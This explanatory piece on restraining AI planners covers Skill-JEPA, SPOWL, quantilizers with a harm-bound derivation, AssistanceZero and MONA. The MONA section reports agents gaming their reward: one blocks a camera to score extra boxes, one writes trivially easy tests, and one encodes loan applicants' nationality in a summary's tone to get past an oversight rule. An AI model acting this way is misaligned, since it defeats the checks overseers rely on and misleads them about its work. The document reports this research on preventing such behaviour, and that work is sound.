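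Success on goals 80 steps away rose from 42% to 62%, averaged over four tasks and three world models. In a maze with the four-legged robot, success rose from 49% to 83% when the goal was one cell away and from 0.4% to 38% when it was two cells away. The planner and the recordings were the same in both cases.

Couso Coddou and colleagues prove a limit on the world model's average error for the planner's first samples:

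error on first samples ≤ error on recorded skills + B√(½ KL)

B is the largest possible error, and KL measures how much the recorded skills in a given state differ from the planner's starting distribution. The added term is a tenth of B if KL is 0.02, but if KL is 2, it equals B, so the limit guarantees nothing.

The limit doesn't cover later rounds, when the search moves away from its starting distribution. In a navigation task with goals 80 steps away, choosing the best skills from a single round of samples succeeded 94% of the time, while the full cross-entropy method succeeded only 69%. The extra search made the planner worse even with a better set of actions.

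Developers can still give Skill-JEPA a new goal picture without retraining it. But the decoder makes some movements easy to find and others very unlikely, so how well the robot pursues the new goal depends on what the recordings contain.

### Switching between a planner and a policy

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) describes SPOWL, an agent with both a planner and a cautious policy. At each step, SPOWL takes the planner's proposed action only if learned value functions predict at least as much reward and no more harm than from the policy's action. Otherwise it follows the policy. The planner looks only three steps ahead and supplies more than 60% of the actions.

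In a simulated navigation task, SPOWL, a planner that accounts for safety, earned 26.9 points with a safety cost of 1.5 (each violation adds to the cost). A similar planner that ignored safety earned 27.5 with a cost of 52.3. The highest-scoring model-free method with a safety limit earned 19.2 with a cost of 31.0. Caution reduced the score more on a harder version of the task. SPOWL earned 13.7 with a cost of 4.8, while the planner that ignored safety earned 27.4 with a cost of 179.

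Switching helped because planning worked well when the robot had to push an object past hazards, while the policy was faster at learning to control a complicated four-legged body.

This arrangement weakens retargeting more than any remedy discussed so far. When developers replaced only the guard robot's reward function, its old value function could outweigh the new reward. In SPOWL, an old value function can also cause the system to discard the planner's action and switch to the old policy, so developers would have to retrain both the value function and the policy.

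### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* limits how hard an agent searches without having to detect which plans are bad. Jessica Taylor proposed it while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of an agent that has to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer chooses an action in four steps:

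1. Start with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions human operators would take.
2. Rank the actions by the objective.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions whose probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its original probability.

If q is 0.01, the agent picks from the best 1% of what the operators might do. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, it applies log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits of optimisation.

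Let B(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. For an action it keeps, Q(a) = B(a)/q, because the kept probabilities add up to q and have to be rescaled to add up to 1. For every other action, Q(a) = 0. Therefore Q(a) can never exceed B(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm an action causes, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ B(a)h(a) = baseline harm / q

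(When several actions tie at the cut-off, the definition in Alex Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), divides the remaining probability between them in proportion to B, so the bound still holds.)

If an operator's action causes an accident with probability 0.001, the quantilizer with q at 0.01 causes one with probability at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. The probability reaches that limit only if every dangerous action ranks in the top 1%. If danger is unrelated to rank, the probability stays at 0.001. By contrast, an agent that always takes the top-ranked action causes an accident every time if that action is dangerous.

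Best-of-n sampling obeys a similar rule, because choosing among n answers can make any bad answer at most n times as likely.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to agents whose observed reward is sometimes false. Suppose 100 states show a reward of at least 0.9, but five of them have a true reward of 0. An agent that divides its time equally among the 100 gets an average true reward of at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. An agent that seeks the highest observed reward may spend all its time in one of the five.

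Turner and Baker asked which distribution a quantilizer should start from, and nobody has a general answer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the same problem and adds that developers may not know how much risk to accept. Reducing q will seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build other agents as quantilizers.

The bound is a multiple of the baseline, so it gives little protection if a trusted action has even a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe. It also applies to only one choice at a time, so an agent that makes ten separate choices, each with an accident probability of 0.1, will cause one accident on average. To avoid this, the agent would have to choose a whole plan at once, which requires a trusted distribution of whole plans.

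### A planner that is uncertain about the goal

An agent may also act more carefully if it has to work out what a person wants. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI assistant share a reward, but only the person knows what earns it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a version of Minecraft where the assistant helps build a house without seeing the design, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities.

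AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero. Its network outputs a policy and a value estimate, and also predicts the person's next action and the probability of each block type at every position. Tree search uses these predictions to estimate the results of the assistant's actions. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so placing a block with probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 on average. At p = 0.3 this is −0.4, so the assistant does better to wait or work elsewhere. If the person's next few blocks raise p to 0.9, the expected reward becomes 0.8.

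The table compares AssistanceZero with PPO, a model-free method, on 1,000 houses that were not in the training data. A program that imitates people took the place of the human.

| Assistant | Share of the house the assistant built | Human's building actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 200 |
| PPO, basic version | 0.0% | 203 |
| PPO, best version | 7.2% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 |
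| AssistanceZero, no search after training | 27.3% | 158 |

Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn what the person wanted and how to help from the same noisy reward. Early in training, most blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Human participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. When AssistanceZero built a wall too high and the player removed a block or two, the assistant removed the other extra blocks.

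This gives the user more control over the goal than it gives the developer. The user can change the goal by making a correction, and developers can read which house the network predicts. But both abilities depend on how well the assistant interprets people. Its model of human behaviour came partly from 18 recorded sessions with five players, and a user who builds in an unusual way might mislead the assistant.

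The last row of the table shows that the trained assistant was just as good without search, so the policy already contained the behaviour that planning had produced. Without search, developers could not change what the assistant builds by editing the predicted house.

### Rewarding a policy for one step at a time

Developers can restrain a policy by limiting how far ahead training rewards it for looking. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, whose senior author is Rohin Shah, proposed *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. An ordinary agent learns to choose the action that maximises its reward now plus all the rewards that follow. A MONA agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

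rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training encourages only the steps that make sense to the overseer.

In one of their tests, an agent on a grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every move. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can push in both boxes if it first blocks the camera with one of them. Suppose the intended solution, pushing in one box, takes 10 moves and the trick takes 25. The intended solution earns 0.90 and the trick 1.75, so an ordinary agent learns the trick. A MONA agent gets nothing for blocking the camera unless the overseer approves of that move. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the experiment, and ordinary training led to the trick in 91.5% of cases, while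 MONA led to it in none.

Farquhar and colleagues found the same pattern with language models. One model had to write tests for a program and then a program that passed them, and ordinary training taught it to write very easy tests. Another had to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decide on the loans from the summaries. Ordinary training taught it to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. MONA prevented both behaviours, although the overseer gave the same feedback as in ordinary training.

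The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a separate, unchanging model, the loan agent learned to pass nationality to that model. MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers, and it may keep an agent from learning brilliant strategies that its overseer doesn't understand.

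Good approval is hard to automate. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the agent did what its developers intended 99.9% of the time with a perfect overseer, but only 11.9% of the time with the best learned overseer. The learned overseer also prevented the trick, but the agent mostly failed to finish the task. These results come from small pilot runs.

MONA helps developers set a goal safely, but it does not make the finished policy easier to read or retarget. To change the goal, they have to change the approval and retrain the policy. If the approval function were available when the agent acts, the agent could use it to score each possible next action. The agent would then be a planner that looks one step ahead. Developers could replace its objective, but its search could also find actions that the approval function overrates.

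### When the restraint contains part of the goal

Several of these remedies make a planner safer by favouring what it has done before. Couso Coddou and colleagues found a sign of this in Skill-JEPA, where skills raised success on Push-T even when they did not make long predictions more accurate. They suggest that skills may also help by concentrating the search on recorded behaviour. In that case, the learned action space partly determines the planner's actions.

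The quantilizer's bound shows how this can conflict with retargeting. Suppose the trusted distribution comes from the delivery robot's old policy, which goes to the storeroom in 1% of its plans and to the office in nearly all the rest. A developer then changes the objective to score plans that go to the storeroom 1 and all others 0.

- If q is 0.01, the top 1% consists entirely of storeroom plans. The robot always goes to the storeroom, but it may cause up to 100 times the baseline harm.
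- If q is 0.1, the harm can be at most 10 times the baseline. But storeroom plans make up only a tenth of the plans the robot chooses from, so it goes there only 10% of the time.

The inequality Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q applies to every outcome, including the one the developer wants. With this trusted distribution, the developer can't reduce the limit on harm below 100 times the baseline without making the robot less obedient. The objective is still easy to find and rewrite, but the old policy's weights determine how much rewriting it changes the robot's behavior.

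A broader distribution reduces the conflict. If the robot had learned from equal numbers of trips to four rooms, a quarter of its plans would go to the storeroom. With q at 0.1, it would always choose one of these, and the harm would be at most 10 times the baseline. But the broader recordings might also include more dangerous driving. If that raised the baseline from 0.001 to 0.01, the limit on harm would be 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, the same as for the narrow distribution with q at 0.01.
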